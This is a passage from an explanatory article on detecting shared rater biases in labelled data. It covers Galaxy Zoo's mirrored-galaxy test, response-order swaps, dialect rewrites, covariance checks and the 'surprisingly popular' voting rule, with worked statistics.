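where s and c are the political positions of the statement and the rater, z is 0 for a fact and 1 for an opinion, and p is how far the rater follows the truth instead of politics. The number a sets how reluctant raters are in general to answer "fact". The model estimates all these values from the labels. It almost always beat majority vote and six other methods, including one that removes unreliable raters.

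In simulations, the model's advantage was largest when raters' politics varied widely. When most raters held similar views, it did no better than the best existing methods.

### Removing spam without removing dissent

Several projects look for carelessness without comparing raters with one another. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of judgments about the beauty of images, had people rate some images twice. It excluded 16 of 145 raters, using criteria that included unusually inconsistent repeat ratings and giving nearly the same score to everything. *Whose View of Safety?* used attention checks, working time and the number of comments, followed by manual inspection. Dialect readers would pass such checks, but so would raters who misread the text in the same way every time, so the checks neither strengthen nor correct a shared error.

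Some evidence suggests that such checks improve the data. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), excluding junior raters who had spent less than a minute per research pitch raised average accuracy from 25.3% to 31.7%, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance. The same rule didn't help with experts, whose majority vote was right 41.6% of the time before the exclusions and 39.7% after.

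*The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) checked whether raters' answers were coherent. Raters estimated the probability that one option was better than another, and separately the probability of the reverse. Dropping raters whose two estimates added up to more than 1.1 made the measured preferences clearer but left only 29 of 60 raters. A filter this strict could remove people who understand the items but are bad at estimating probabilities.

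Independent gold labels can correct the error if they cover enough of the posts that raters misread. When the gold answers are correct, misreaders score 10% on dialect posts and dialect readers score 90%. If the gold set contains only other posts, both groups score 90%. If a tenth of the set is dialect posts, misreaders score 82%, which is still above a pass mark of 80%. Project staff therefore have to suspect the dialect problem before they can choose gold questions that reveal it.

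A filter can also compare raters only with their own group. Misreaders match one another 82% of the time, as do dialect readers, while a random clicker matches either group only half the time. The filter therefore removes the clicker and keeps both readings.

NUTMEG is a more elaborate version of this idea. It estimates each rater's reliability together with a separate label for every group. In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values. But it needs enough raters from each group. To reach 92% accuracy on a group's views, it needed five labels per item from the whole crowd when the group made up 30% of the crowd, and more than 15 when the group made up 10%.

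On real data, NUTMEG's labels produced better models of politeness ratings but made no significant difference for offensiveness. The method also treats each group's view as correct for that group. If one group misreads a dialect post as offensive and another doesn't, NUTMEG would show that the groups disagree, but not that the first group has misread the post.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) starts from a model of the majority's safety judgments and adds rules specific to underrepresented groups. These rules can restore objections that a majority vote would erase. But they can only make content count as more unsafe, so they wouldn't help when the majority considers a post unsafe and readers who speak its dialect consider it harmless.

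Keeping every rater's labels lets researchers revisit these decisions later. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* recommends publishing individual labels and, where responsible, raters' demographic details, and explaining how the project recruited and selected them. The main risk is to privacy, since a record of someone's hate speech labels can reveal their beliefs.

Labels from rejected raters matter as well. Fleisig and colleagues asked other researchers for unfiltered data and found that spammers' answers regularly get lost over time. Published descriptions may not be detailed enough to make up for the missing labels. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of papers from 2018 to 2025, records whether each paper describes any quality control, but it uses a single yes-or-no category for attention checks, gold questions and the removal of bad raters. A "yes"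 doesn't show whether a project removed people for failing to read the items or for disagreeing with the majority.

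## Finding shared errors by changing the item or the task

Gold questions can reveal a shared misreading only if someone already knows the right answers. An invariance test doesn't require those answers. Researchers make a change to an item that has a known effect on the correct label, then check whether the raters' labels show that effect. Astronomers ran such a test when they mirrored pictures of galaxies that volunteers were classifying.

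### Mirrored galaxies

Galaxy Zoo, the predecessor of Galaxy Zoo 2, opened in July 2007. Volunteers looked at pictures of galaxies and clicked one of six buttons, including clockwise spiral, anticlockwise spiral and elliptical (a smooth galaxy without arms). According to Bit by Bit's *Galaxy Zoo*, they first had to classify 11 of 15 known galaxies correctly.

Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, analysed about 35 million of these votes, an average of 39 per galaxy. Among galaxies for which more than 80% of voters chose the same button, 18,471 were anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 were clockwise, a ratio of about 52 to 48. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in a sample this large. Cosmologists expect the two directions to be equally common, so either they were wrong or the volunteers shared a bias.

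Mirroring a picture turns an anticlockwise spiral into a clockwise one. A real excess of anticlockwise galaxies should therefore have produced more clockwise votes on the mirrored pictures, whereas a bias among the volunteers towards anticlockwise should still have produced more anticlockwise votes. The team put mirrored pictures of 91,303 galaxies on the site, along with black-and-white pictures of the same galaxies in their original orientation. Each picture received about 22 votes.

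The excess stayed. Galaxy Zoo's *In the eye of the beholder?*, a blog post by the team, reports that anticlockwise votes made up 0.522 of all votes for a direction before mirroring and 0.512 after. Let q be the true share of anticlockwise spirals and b the amount that the volunteers' shared bias adds to it. Mirroring changes the true share to 1 − q but leaves the bias alone, so

q + b = 0.522 and (1 − q) + b = 0.512.

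Adding the equations gives 1 + 2b = 1.034, so b is 0.017. Subtracting them gives 2q − 1 = 0.010, so q is 0.505. The bias therefore explains most of the excess. The team's error margins imply a standard error of about 0.003 for q, so chance could explain the rest.

The calculation assumes that the bias was equally strong for both sets of pictures. The team should have kept the original colour pictures on the site as a control group, but left them out because of a miscommunication. The older votes couldn't replace them because volunteers' behaviour had changed; for instance, they clicked "star/don't know" more often. The team used the black-and-white pictures instead, after finding that removing the colour didn't affect the choice of direction. The older votes on colour pictures were also 52.2% anticlockwise, which offers some support.

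Land and colleagues also counted the galaxies that passed the 80% rule both before and after mirroring, and found 739 spirals in each direction. The exact tie is partly luck, because chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 38 with this many galaxies.

Mirroring can't reveal an error that reverses when the image does. Volunteers judged a galaxy's rotation from its arms, which gives the right direction for about 96% of spirals. For the other 4%, a volunteer who sees the arms correctly will get the rotation wrong in both the original and the mirrored image, but will still pass the test because the two answers are opposite.

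### Why volunteers favoured anticlockwise

In the comments under the blog post, Land blamed the website's layout, which put the anticlockwise button in the middle. Another team member objected that this couldn't explain why the physicist Michael Longo had found a similar excess without using the site. Alternatively, people may see anticlockwise spirals more easily. Swapping the two buttons could separate these explanations, though mirroring the pictures can't. After the swap, the excess would be clockwise if the layout caused it, but still anticlockwise if perception did.

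Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that volunteers who saw a direction in a galaxy almost always saw the same one. Volunteers disagreed instead about whether the galaxy had visible arms at all. The extra anticlockwise votes therefore came from people who would otherwise have clicked "elliptical" or "edge-on", not "clockwise".

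To confirm this, Hayes and colleagues had software do one or both parts of the task. One program picked out the spirals using measurements that contained no information about direction. Another judged the direction, and it correctly gave the opposite answer when a picture was mirrored in all but 5 of 29,250 cases. The table covers galaxies for which at least half the votes, actual or predicted, were for a spiral with a visible direction.

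| Who picked the spirals | Who judged the direction | Anticlockwise | Clockwise | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | Volunteers | 25,625 | 24,572 | 4.7 |
| Volunteers | Software | 25,417 | 24,780 | 2.8 |
| Software | Volunteers | 19,829 | 19,743 | 0.4 |
| Software | Software | 19,800 | 19,772 | 0.1 |

The excess nearly disappears when software picks the spirals, even if volunteers still judge the direction. So the bias lies in which galaxies people recognise as spirals. The mirror data show how large it is. If volunteers recognise anticlockwise spirals k times as often as clockwise ones, the odds of an anticlockwise vote before and after mirroring multiply to k²:

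(0.522/0.478) × (0.512/0.488) ≈ 1.146, so k ≈ 1.07.

A 7% difference in recognition is enough to produce the whole bias. Such a difference could also explain Longo's excess. Longo mirrored pictures at random during labelling, which should cancel a preference for one direction. But Longo had first selected galaxies that looked clear, and Land and colleagues suggest that this selection may have favoured anticlockwise spirals.

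Land and colleagues corrected their own data by lowering the threshold for clockwise spirals from 80% to 78% of votes, which brought the counts for the two directions to 18,467 and 18,471. This correction assumes that the two directions are equally common, so the corrected data can't test that assumption. Researchers can still use the data to compare different parts of the sky.

### Whether a small real excess remains

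Shamir (2023), in *Large-scale asymmetry in the distribution of galaxy spin directions*, argues that the mirror data contain a real excess of 1% to 2%. After mirroring, clockwise votes rose slightly and anticlockwise votes fell slightly, as they would if the sky had a few more anticlockwise spirals. This is the same remainder as q = 0.505, or about 2% more anticlockwise than clockwise galaxies. Shamir accepts that the result isn't statistically significant and says the sample was too small.

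Shamir's significance calculation is doubtful. Its galaxy counts, such as 5,044 clockwise spirals, equal the weighted average vote shares multiplied by 91,303, and many of those votes were for galaxies on which volunteers disagreed.

Shamir also objects that Hayes and colleagues left out measurements that correlate with direction when they trained the program that picked the spirals. But a program that can't distinguish the directions should keep the same fraction of each, preserving any real excess. With a looser cut-off, the program picked 60,163 galaxies, and volunteers labelled 205 fewer of them anticlockwise than clockwise. If q were 0.505, anticlockwise labels should have outnumbered clockwise ones by about 600, give or take 245.

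Other data are less clear. Patel and Desmond (2024), in *No evidence for anisotropy in galaxy spin directions*, reanalysed seven public datasets and found no convincing sign that spin directions vary across the sky. They think an overall preference for one direction most likely comes from biased labelling. But two of their datasets contain software labels for nearly the same set of about 139,000 galaxies, one made from the original pictures and the other from mirrored ones. The anticlockwise share was 50.3% with the original pictures and 49.5% with the mirrored ones, so the excess reversed. The same equations give almost no bias and a true share of 50.4%. The excess could be real, or it could come from a biased selection made before the mirroring, which mirroring can't undo.

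The argument continues with data from newer telescopes. *Symmetry in Hyper Suprime-Cam galaxy spin directions* (2024) responds to one of Shamir's later claims, and *The distribution of galaxy rotation in JWST Advanced Deep Extragalactic Survey* (2025) reports a stronger asymmetry in the early universe. Whatever the outcome, the volunteers' bias of 1.7 points is more than three times the half point in dispute.

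### Sharp and blurred pictures

A galaxy's type doesn't depend on the sharpness of its picture. In *Systematic Labeling Bias in Galaxy Morphologies*, Cabrera-Vives, Miller and Schneider (2018) used this fact to test labels without altering any pictures. They grouped galaxies by true size, true brightness and distance, then compared sharper and blurrier pictures within each group. The share of galaxies labeled spiral fell as the pictures became blurrier, when it should have stayed about the same. In one case, more than 95% of volunteers called a galaxy elliptical, although a picture from the Hubble Space Telescope clearly shows spiral arms.

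The researchers compared each galaxy type's share at a given sharpness with its share in the sharpest pictures of the same group, and used the typical gap as their measure of bias. In the volunteers' original labels, the bias was no smaller for galaxies on which 80% of volunteers agreed than for those on which 50% agreed. Blur hides the spiral arms from everyone, so even near-unanimous votes for "elliptical" aren't reliable.

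The comparison also provides a correction. Suppose that 60% of a group's sharpest pictures get the label "spiral", but only 36% of its blurred ones do. If the true mix is the same and nobody mistakes an elliptical for a spiral, volunteers have missed 24 spirals in every 100 blurred pictures. These are among the 64 labelled "elliptical", so the chance that such a galaxy is really a spiral is

(0.60 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 37.5%.

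This corrects the totals and gives each label a probability, but doesn't identify the individual spirals that volunteers missed.

Galaxy Zoo's own 2009 correction also compared nearer and more distant galaxies, but it made smaller changes where volunteers agreed more, on the assumption that agreement meant they were right. Cabrera-Vives and colleagues found that this correction reduced the bias among galaxies with at least 50% agreement, but much less among those with at least 80%.

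Their method treats the labels of the sharpest pictures as correct, so it misses any error that is equally common in sharp and blurred pictures. It would also count real differences as bias if the galaxies within a group weren't truly alike. A later Galaxy Zoo project dealt with this second problem by degrading sharp pictures and asking volunteers to classify them. *Mitigating Bias in Deep Learning* (2023) instead tries to train an unbiased classifier directly on the biased labels.

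### Designing a test for other labels

For most other labels, no change reverses the right answer as mirroring does, so researchers usually have to make a change that should have no effect. Suppose that raters' average score is t + b for the original item and t + b + d for the changed one, where t is the true value, b is the shared error and d is the effect of the change. Subtracting one score from the other leaves only d, because b cancels out. A difference shows that raters respond to something irrelevant, but b may still be large if there is no difference.

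The researchers first need to make sure the change is irrelevant. They should then assign raters to versions at random and collect all the labels during the same period, so that a change in the crowd doesn't look like an effect of the new version. Each rater should see only one version of an item, because people may remember and repeat their first answer. Some raters should also label unchanged items twice, to show how much answers vary when the item and task stay the same.

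*LLMAdBench* (2026) shows why the change has to be irrelevant to the judgment. People compared chatbot responses containing advertising, with and without a label identifying the advertising. A different choice when the label is present isn't necessarily an error, because people may reasonably care whether they are reading an advertisement. Random halves of the data gave nearly identical results (a reliability of about 0.97), but this doesn't rule out a bias shared by all the raters, which would appear in both halves.

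### Swapping two responses

When raters choose between two AI responses, swapping the order shouldn't change their choice. Suppose 60% of raters choose response A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average, 55%, estimates the preference for A without the effect of position, and half the difference, 5 percentage points, is the advantage of coming first. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used the same arithmetic on an AI evaluator's scores and found that the part due to order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part due to content.

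When an individual rater reverses a preference after two responses swap positions, that is weak evidence of position bias, because people also reverse without a swap. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, with nothing swapped, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), AI judges chose the same position before and after a swap 24% to 53% of the time, while random choices would match half the time. For human raters, a more useful comparison is how often they choose the first position twice and how often they choose the second position twice, which should be equal if the reversals are just noise.

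At least one recent test on people found no position bias. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), three crowd workers judged each pair of answers about long videos, with the intended answer in a random position. The workers favoured neither position, whereas AI judges showed a bias. But the interface underlined the differences between the answers, and workers typically spent several minutes on the task, so the result may not apply to quick choices.

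*Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which programmers choose much faster. It shows two suggested pieces of code, one above the other. Pressing tab accepts the top one, and pressing shift and tab together accepts the bottom one. The median vote took seven seconds. Chi and colleagues randomised the order so that no AI model gains from having its code on top more often, but this doesn't remove the effect of position from individual votes. If a fifth of the programmers always took the top suggestion, a model that the others preferred 70% of the time would win only 66% of votes.

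Swapping can't detect a bias towards something in the response itself. If raters choose a false answer because it sounds confident, they will probably choose it in either position.

### Rewriting a text in another dialect

Sap and colleagues told raters about a tweet's author. Researchers could instead show some raters a translation of the tweet into standard English. If the two versions mean the same thing but one gets more "toxic" labels, the raters are responding to the dialect.

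Rewriting a text in another dialect can easily change more than the dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) examined a collection of tweets that crowd workers had translated from African American English. The workers had often removed swearwords without being asked to, so a translation's lower toxicity rating could be due to the missing swearwords. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had people check whether each translation kept the original's meaning, whether the original sounded natural, and whether it contained words that only looked offensive.

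*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses a design that researchers could also use with human raters. The study gave 19 AI models 35 pairs of short texts, each pair with the same content in two dialects, and compared how often the models answered "yes" to questions such as whether a text was toxic. Because the comparison is within pairs, subject matter can't explain differences in the answers.

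Even a careful rewrite can't show which version raters judged correctly. It also can't reveal misunderstandings that occur in both dialects, such as raters taking a joke literally.

### Changing the screen or the raters

Researchers can also keep the same items and change the task, as when ImageNet's raters saw several possible labels at once instead of one. In Kern and colleagues' experiment with five screen layouts, the majority hate speech labels from any two layouts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60. Some of this disagreement is noise, because each layout had only three raters per tweet. Comparing two separate crowds on the same layout would show how much. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) includes such a check in a similar experiment with AI raters, in which seven language models labelled the same 3,000 tweets three times under each of 12 task designs.

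Randomising the layout does not expose a mistake that raters make in every layout. Finding such a mistake may require an answer key, like the one that revealed the missed errors in Beck and colleagues' emissions task.

Recruiting a separate group can reveal errors that come from who the raters are. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of people who had used AI coding tools with the majority choice of newly recruited raters. The two matched on 83% of code completions, 70% of chat responses and 67% of code edits. These figures are rough because the comparison included only 30 items. The disagreements aren't necessarily errors, because the original users knew what they wanted the code to do.

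Two groups can also agree because they share a bias. Longo and the Galaxy Zoo volunteers both labeled the spiral direction of the same 2,388 galaxies and agreed on 2,378. Land and colleagues rechecked the other ten and found that Longo's labels were wrong. Both sets of labels contained more anticlockwise than clockwise spirals, but their near-perfect agreement couldn't show whether the sky really has more anticlockwise spirals or the excess came from how people had selected the galaxies.

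## Finding shared errors from the labels alone

Tests that mirror a picture or change a screen layout require people to label something again, but often the raters have moved on and only their old labels remain. Patterns of agreement in those labels can show that some raters share an influence that others don't, but not which raters are right. They can also miss an influence that affects everyone.

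### What the covariances show

In a yes/no task, yes is coded as 1 and no as 0, and p is the share of items whose true answer is yes. A rater's sensitivity is the share of true yes items that the rater labels yes, and specificity is the share of true no items that the rater labels no. Their sum minus one, written d, measures how well the rater distinguishes yes items from no items. It is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who answers at random.

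The covariance of two raters' labels is the share of items on which both say yes, minus the product of their separate yes rates. When the true answer changes from no to yes, rater i's chance of saying yes rises by dᵢ. Under conditional independence, nothing else links the two raters' labels, so

cov(i, j) = p(1 − p) × dᵢ × dⱼ.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) proves an equivalent formula and uses it to rank raters without an answer key. The covariances are the same whether the raters are good or equally consistent but wrong, so the method has to assume, for example, that most raters do better than chance. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) also uses the joint covariances of three raters at a time to find p.

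Four raters can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way uses every d once. Conditional independence therefore requires that

cov(1,2) × cov(3,4) = cov(1,3) × cov(2,4) = cov(1,4) × cov(2,3).

Suppose that half the posts in a dataset are offensive and that four independent raters are each right 80% of the time. The covariance between any two raters' labels is then 0.09, and the product of any two covariances is 0.0081. Now suppose that a fifth of both the offensive and the inoffensive posts contain a swearword, and that raters 1 and 2 label all of these posts offensive. The covariance between raters 1 and 2 rises to 0.112, the covariance between raters 3 and 4 stays at 0.09, and the other four covariances fall to 0.072. The product of the first two covariances is now 0.0101, while the other two products are each 0.0052, so the three products are no longer equal.

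This failure shows that either raters 1 and 2 or raters 3 and 4 share a source of error. Adding a fifth, independent rater shows which pair it is. If the pair is 1 and 2, the equalities fail in every group of four that contains both and hold in the others. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) uses this idea to score each pair by adding up the discrepancies over the remaining raters. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) instead calculates accuracies separately from each trio in a group of four and checks whether the answers are consistent. Tests on three benchmark datasets showed that this check can detect when the calculation is working, but the raters in those tests were computer programs.

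The test can fail even without a shared bias, because errors also cluster when some items are harder than others, and this usually breaks the equalities too. The test also needs the same raters to label many of the same items. Parisi and colleagues' formula for sampling error gives each covariance in the example a standard error of about 0.007 with 1,000 posts, small enough to reveal the problem. But many crowd workers label only a handful of items. In that case, a project could treat a group, such as the raters from one country, as a single rater by taking one random member's label for each item.

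### When every rater follows the same misleading feature

Suppose that all the raters respond to a feature f, such as swearing, instead of the true label z. Once f is fixed, their labels are independent of one another and of the truth:

P(y₁, …, yₙ | f, z) = P(y₁ | f) × … × P(yₙ | f).

This is the usual conditional independence assumption with f in place of z. Let v be the share of items that have the feature, and let gᵢ be the amount by which the feature raises rater i's chance of saying yes. The earlier argument now gives

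cov(i, j) = v(1 − v) × gᵢ × gⱼ.

All three products equal [v(1 − v)]² × g₁g₂g₃g₄, so the equalities hold exactly. The labels also have the same distribution as they would if f were the true label, so no statistic calculated from the labels could distinguish the two cases. A Dawid-Skene model with unlimited data would therefore recover f and estimate each rater's accuracy at detecting f.

For example, suppose that half the posts are offensive, half contain a swearword, and 70% have both properties or neither. Each rater judges offensiveness by looking for swearwords, which they detect with 90% accuracy. The model will estimate that the raters are 90% accurate, but they are right about offensiveness only 66% of the time. Combining many raters' labels raises accuracy to just 70%.

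Adding one rater who judges offensiveness itself, with 90% accuracy, doesn't expose the problem. This rater's covariance with each of the others is still proportional to the other rater's g, so the equalities hold, and the model estimates the only good rater's accuracy at 66%. With two such raters and two who follow swearwords, the equalities fail. The covariance is 0.16 for two raters of the same kind and 0.064 for a mixed pair. But this pattern is symmetrical, so the covariances reveal two groups but not which one is right.

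Parisi and colleagues study a related case, in which a "cartel" of raters votes for its own target. A cartel among otherwise independent raters adds a second pattern to the covariances, and their aggregation method can tolerate a small enough cartel. If every rater belongs to the cartel, the method can recover only the cartel's target.

The test can also miss a bias when raters respond partly to the truth. If the raters are equally accurate and the bias affects them all equally, all six covariances are the same, so the equalities hold however strong the bias is.

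*CARE* (2026), a method for combining AI judges' scores, allows for several hidden factors that influence those scores. It shows that a model with only one hidden factor gives the judges biased weights. Extra factors help when judges differ in how much weight they give quality relative to, say, length. Researchers still need a reason to identify one of the factors as quality. *AltRA-Test* simulates human raters who, when they err, choose the same wrong label half the time. Its method for testing AI models against human labels is less affected by such errors than the alternatives are.

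### Asking raters what others will say

Asking raters one extra question as they label can sometimes separate a knowledgeable minority from a mistaken majority. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to give their own answer and to predict the share of other people who will give each answer. Their rule chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

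The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, whereas people who know about Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer.

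In Prelec and colleagues' idealised model of this question, 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but because it isn't, 67% do. People know both percentages but not which applies, so their predictions of the yes vote fall in between. Those who vote yes predict 86% and those who vote no predict 71%, for an average of 81%. The actual yes vote of 67% is lower, so the rule picks "no".

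Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues constructed a second case with exactly the same votes and confidence levels, this time asking whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Again 67% say yes, yes voters are 67% sure, and no voters are 83% sure. But here people predict on average that only 42% will say yes. The actual share is higher, so the method correctly selects "yes". Any rule that uses only votes and confidence must give both questions the same answer and get one of them wrong.

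Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, the only topic tested on Mechanical Turk workers. Those workers mostly predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

The art prices resemble the rare blood cells that crowds missed. In both cases, people assume that such items are rare, and the vote counts that assumption once per person. An average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule reduced the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

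Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the rule on future events.

| Who predicted what | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 216 American football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with the best scores on a football quiz, same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Mechanical Turk workers, 110 US election races | 79.1% | 80.0% |
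| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, same races | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Workers with a perfect score on a politics quiz, same races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Mostly basketball fans, 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better than a majority vote among people who had shown they knew the subject, but the differences are too small to be convincing. Future events are also a hard test, because nobody knows the answer yet. A labelling task with a knowledgeable minority is closer to the Philadelphia question.

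Later versions ask for less detailed predictions. In *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues, 2026), 720 Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about the correct order of four places, films or artworks. Some predicted only which option others would most often put first. The method beat conventional voting rules, even where neither the votes nor the predictions alone were better than guessing. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) reports a similar advantage when people rank only part of a longer list. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes a method that uses people's predictions to find experts whose past performance is unknown. It outperformed existing methods on 500 two-choice problems.

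The rule works on a shared misreading only if the minority knows that others misread. In the example of the harmless dialect posts, 60% of raters misread them, and 58% of all labels are "offensive". The misreaders expect others to read the posts as they do, so they might predict 90% "offensive" labels. If the dialect readers know how common the misreading is and predict 58%, the average prediction is 77%, so "harmless" is surprisingly popular. But if the dialect readers also expect everyone to read as they do, they predict 10%. The average prediction then matches the actual 58%, so neither label is surprisingly popular. The rule also fails when nobody has the missing information, as when blur hides a galaxy's spiral arms from every volunteer.

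### Letting models flag suspect labels

Software can search existing labels for mistakes without asking raters more questions. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) uses a method called confident learning, in which a model predicts the label of each item without having trained on that item. The method flags an item if the model's confidence in a different label is at least as high as its average confidence in that label for items that already carry it. People then check only the flagged items, so the method can miss errors. Across ten popular test sets, it found that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Correcting the errors found didn't change how AI models ranked on these benchmarks.

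This method works well when most similar items have the right label. A tiger labelled "tiger cat" stands out because ImageNet has a separate class full of correctly labelled tigers. But suppose raters have labelled 80% of harmless dialect posts offensive, and the dialect is the only relevant feature the model can detect. The model will give every such post an 80% chance of being offensive, so the 20% with correct labels will look suspicious. If the people who check the flagged labels also misread the dialect, they will replace those correct labels with wrong ones.

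Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, avoid this problem by testing labels against the labels' own definition. In research on automatic summaries, a summary counts as faithful only if the source supports every sentence in it. Zhang and colleagues suspected that people instead accept a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models score each sentence, then compared the human labels with the lowest sentence score, which follows the definition, and with the average score, which matches the suspected habit.

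On two of four benchmarks, the average score matched the human labels better than the lowest score did for all five models. On the other two, this was true for three models. The models' mistakes could have produced this result, because one false alarm can ruin the lowest score but barely affects the average. To check this, a person labelled 492 sentences without seeing the models' answers. The models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to remain valid.

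Zhang and colleagues also examined summaries that carried the label "faithful" but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence.

| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

These are errors of fact under the stated definition. The confirmation rates are rough, though, since five confirmed out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Some of the errors may not come from raters' judgments, because many in HaluEval were website boilerplate left in the summaries, and the benchmarks had converted several kinds of rating into a single yes or no.

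A disagreement between people and a model is hard to interpret when there is no definition to check it against. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) point out that the model may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. They had 13 language models and 165 crowd workers repeat labelling tasks from 14 political science studies, and also did the tasks themselves as the three trained coders. The models and the crowd workers disagreed most on texts that the trained coders also disagreed on, and clearer instructions increased agreement.

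Nakamura and colleagues therefore suggest using disagreement between models to choose texts for human review. This should find ambiguous texts efficiently, but it will miss any text that all the models mislabel in the same way. The three coders, who have similar training, could make the same mistake.

### Tracking the label and the bias together

Some projects can still collect new judgments about an old label and have to decide when to stop. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a method that keeps a running estimate of both whether the label is correct and whether a shared bias is affecting its reviewers. After each judgment, it chooses to accept the label, request another review, get a new label, pay for arbitration or leave the case unresolved.

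Let w be how informative a review is and d the push that an active bias gives towards supporting the current label. The chance that a reviewer supports the label is

σ(w + d × u) if the label is correct, and σ(−w + d × u) if it is wrong,

where u is 1 if the bias is active and 0 otherwise, and σ turns the sum into a probability. With w = 1 and d = 2, reviewers support a wrong label under bias 73% of the time. They support a correct label without bias equally often, so no number of reviews can separate these two cases.

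Suppose that a label starts with a 60% chance of being correct, that the bias has a 25% chance of being active, and that seven out of ten reviewers support the label. A model that assumes independent reviewers then gives the label a 99% chance of being correct, while JABER gives it 81%. If the label is wrong and the bias is active, more such reviews will leave JABER's estimate near 82%, while the other model's estimate approaches 100%. JABER can then switch to a fresh label or to arbitration, which the bias may affect less.

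JABER assumes that each label is one of two options, that the bias stays fixed while a case is under review, and that the strength of the bias is known. In simulations that met these conditions, JABER cut the combined cost of reviews and mistakes by an average of 4.65% compared with a version that tracked correctness and bias separately. Planning several steps ahead cut costs by 10.05% compared with planning one step ahead.

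Yang and colleagues then tested JABER on 40 factual claims, using language models as reviewers. They deliberately gave eight claims a wrong starting label and supplied background information that was sometimes misleading. JABER ended with no errors, and the version that assumed independence made one. JABER had 2.67% lower costs than the version with separate tracking, but a fixed sequence of checks, chosen in advance with the same model, did equally well. When the researchers reduced the penalties for mistakes and changed the costs in other ways, JABER did 19.33% worse than separate tracking.

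No human crowd took part in this test. JABER also can't estimate the strength of a bias from agreement alone, so Yang and colleagues estimated it for the 40 claims from 16 other claims with known answers. A project with human raters would need a similar set of items with known answers for each kind of bias its organizers suspect.

### How many expert labels an audit needs

A modest number of expert labels can expose a large bias. Suppose that experts label a random sample of items without seeing the crowd's answers. Score an item +1 if only the crowd says yes, −1 if only the expert says yes, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the crowd's net bias, δ. If the crowd and the experts disagree on a share q of items, the variance of the scores is q − δ². For an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items needed is about

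n = 7.85 × (q − δ²)/δ².

The table assumes that the crowd and the experts disagree on 20% of items.

| Net bias towards yes | Only the crowd says yes | Only the expert says yes | Expert labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 20% | 0% | About 30 |
| 10 points | 15% | 5% | About 150 |
| 5 points | 12.5% | 7.5% | About 620 |
| 2 points | 11% | 9% | About 3,900 |

Halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to detect it. At the same rate of disagreement, detecting a bias of 1.7 points, like the one found in Galaxy Zoo using mirrored pictures, would take about 5,400 labels.

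Experts' mistakes can distort the result, even when they are random. Suppose that 10% of items are truly positive and that experts misjudge 5% of the positive items and 5% of the negative ones. They will call 14% of items positive, so a perfect crowd will seem biased towards no by four percentage points. Having several experts label each item reduces this problem, unless the experts make the same mistakes.

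The choice of items for experts to label also matters. If dialect posts make up a tenth of a dataset and the crowd mislabels 62% of them, a random sample of 30 items will contain about two of these errors, while a sample of 30 dialect posts will contain about 19. If the covariances show two camps of raters, experts can focus on the items on which the camps disagree. When one camp is right on 80% of those items, 20 expert labels give an 80% chance of showing which camp it is.

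Experts should also check some items on which all the raters agreed, since an error that every rater makes produces no disagreement. If 1% of the unanimous labels are wrong, experts need to check about 300 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.
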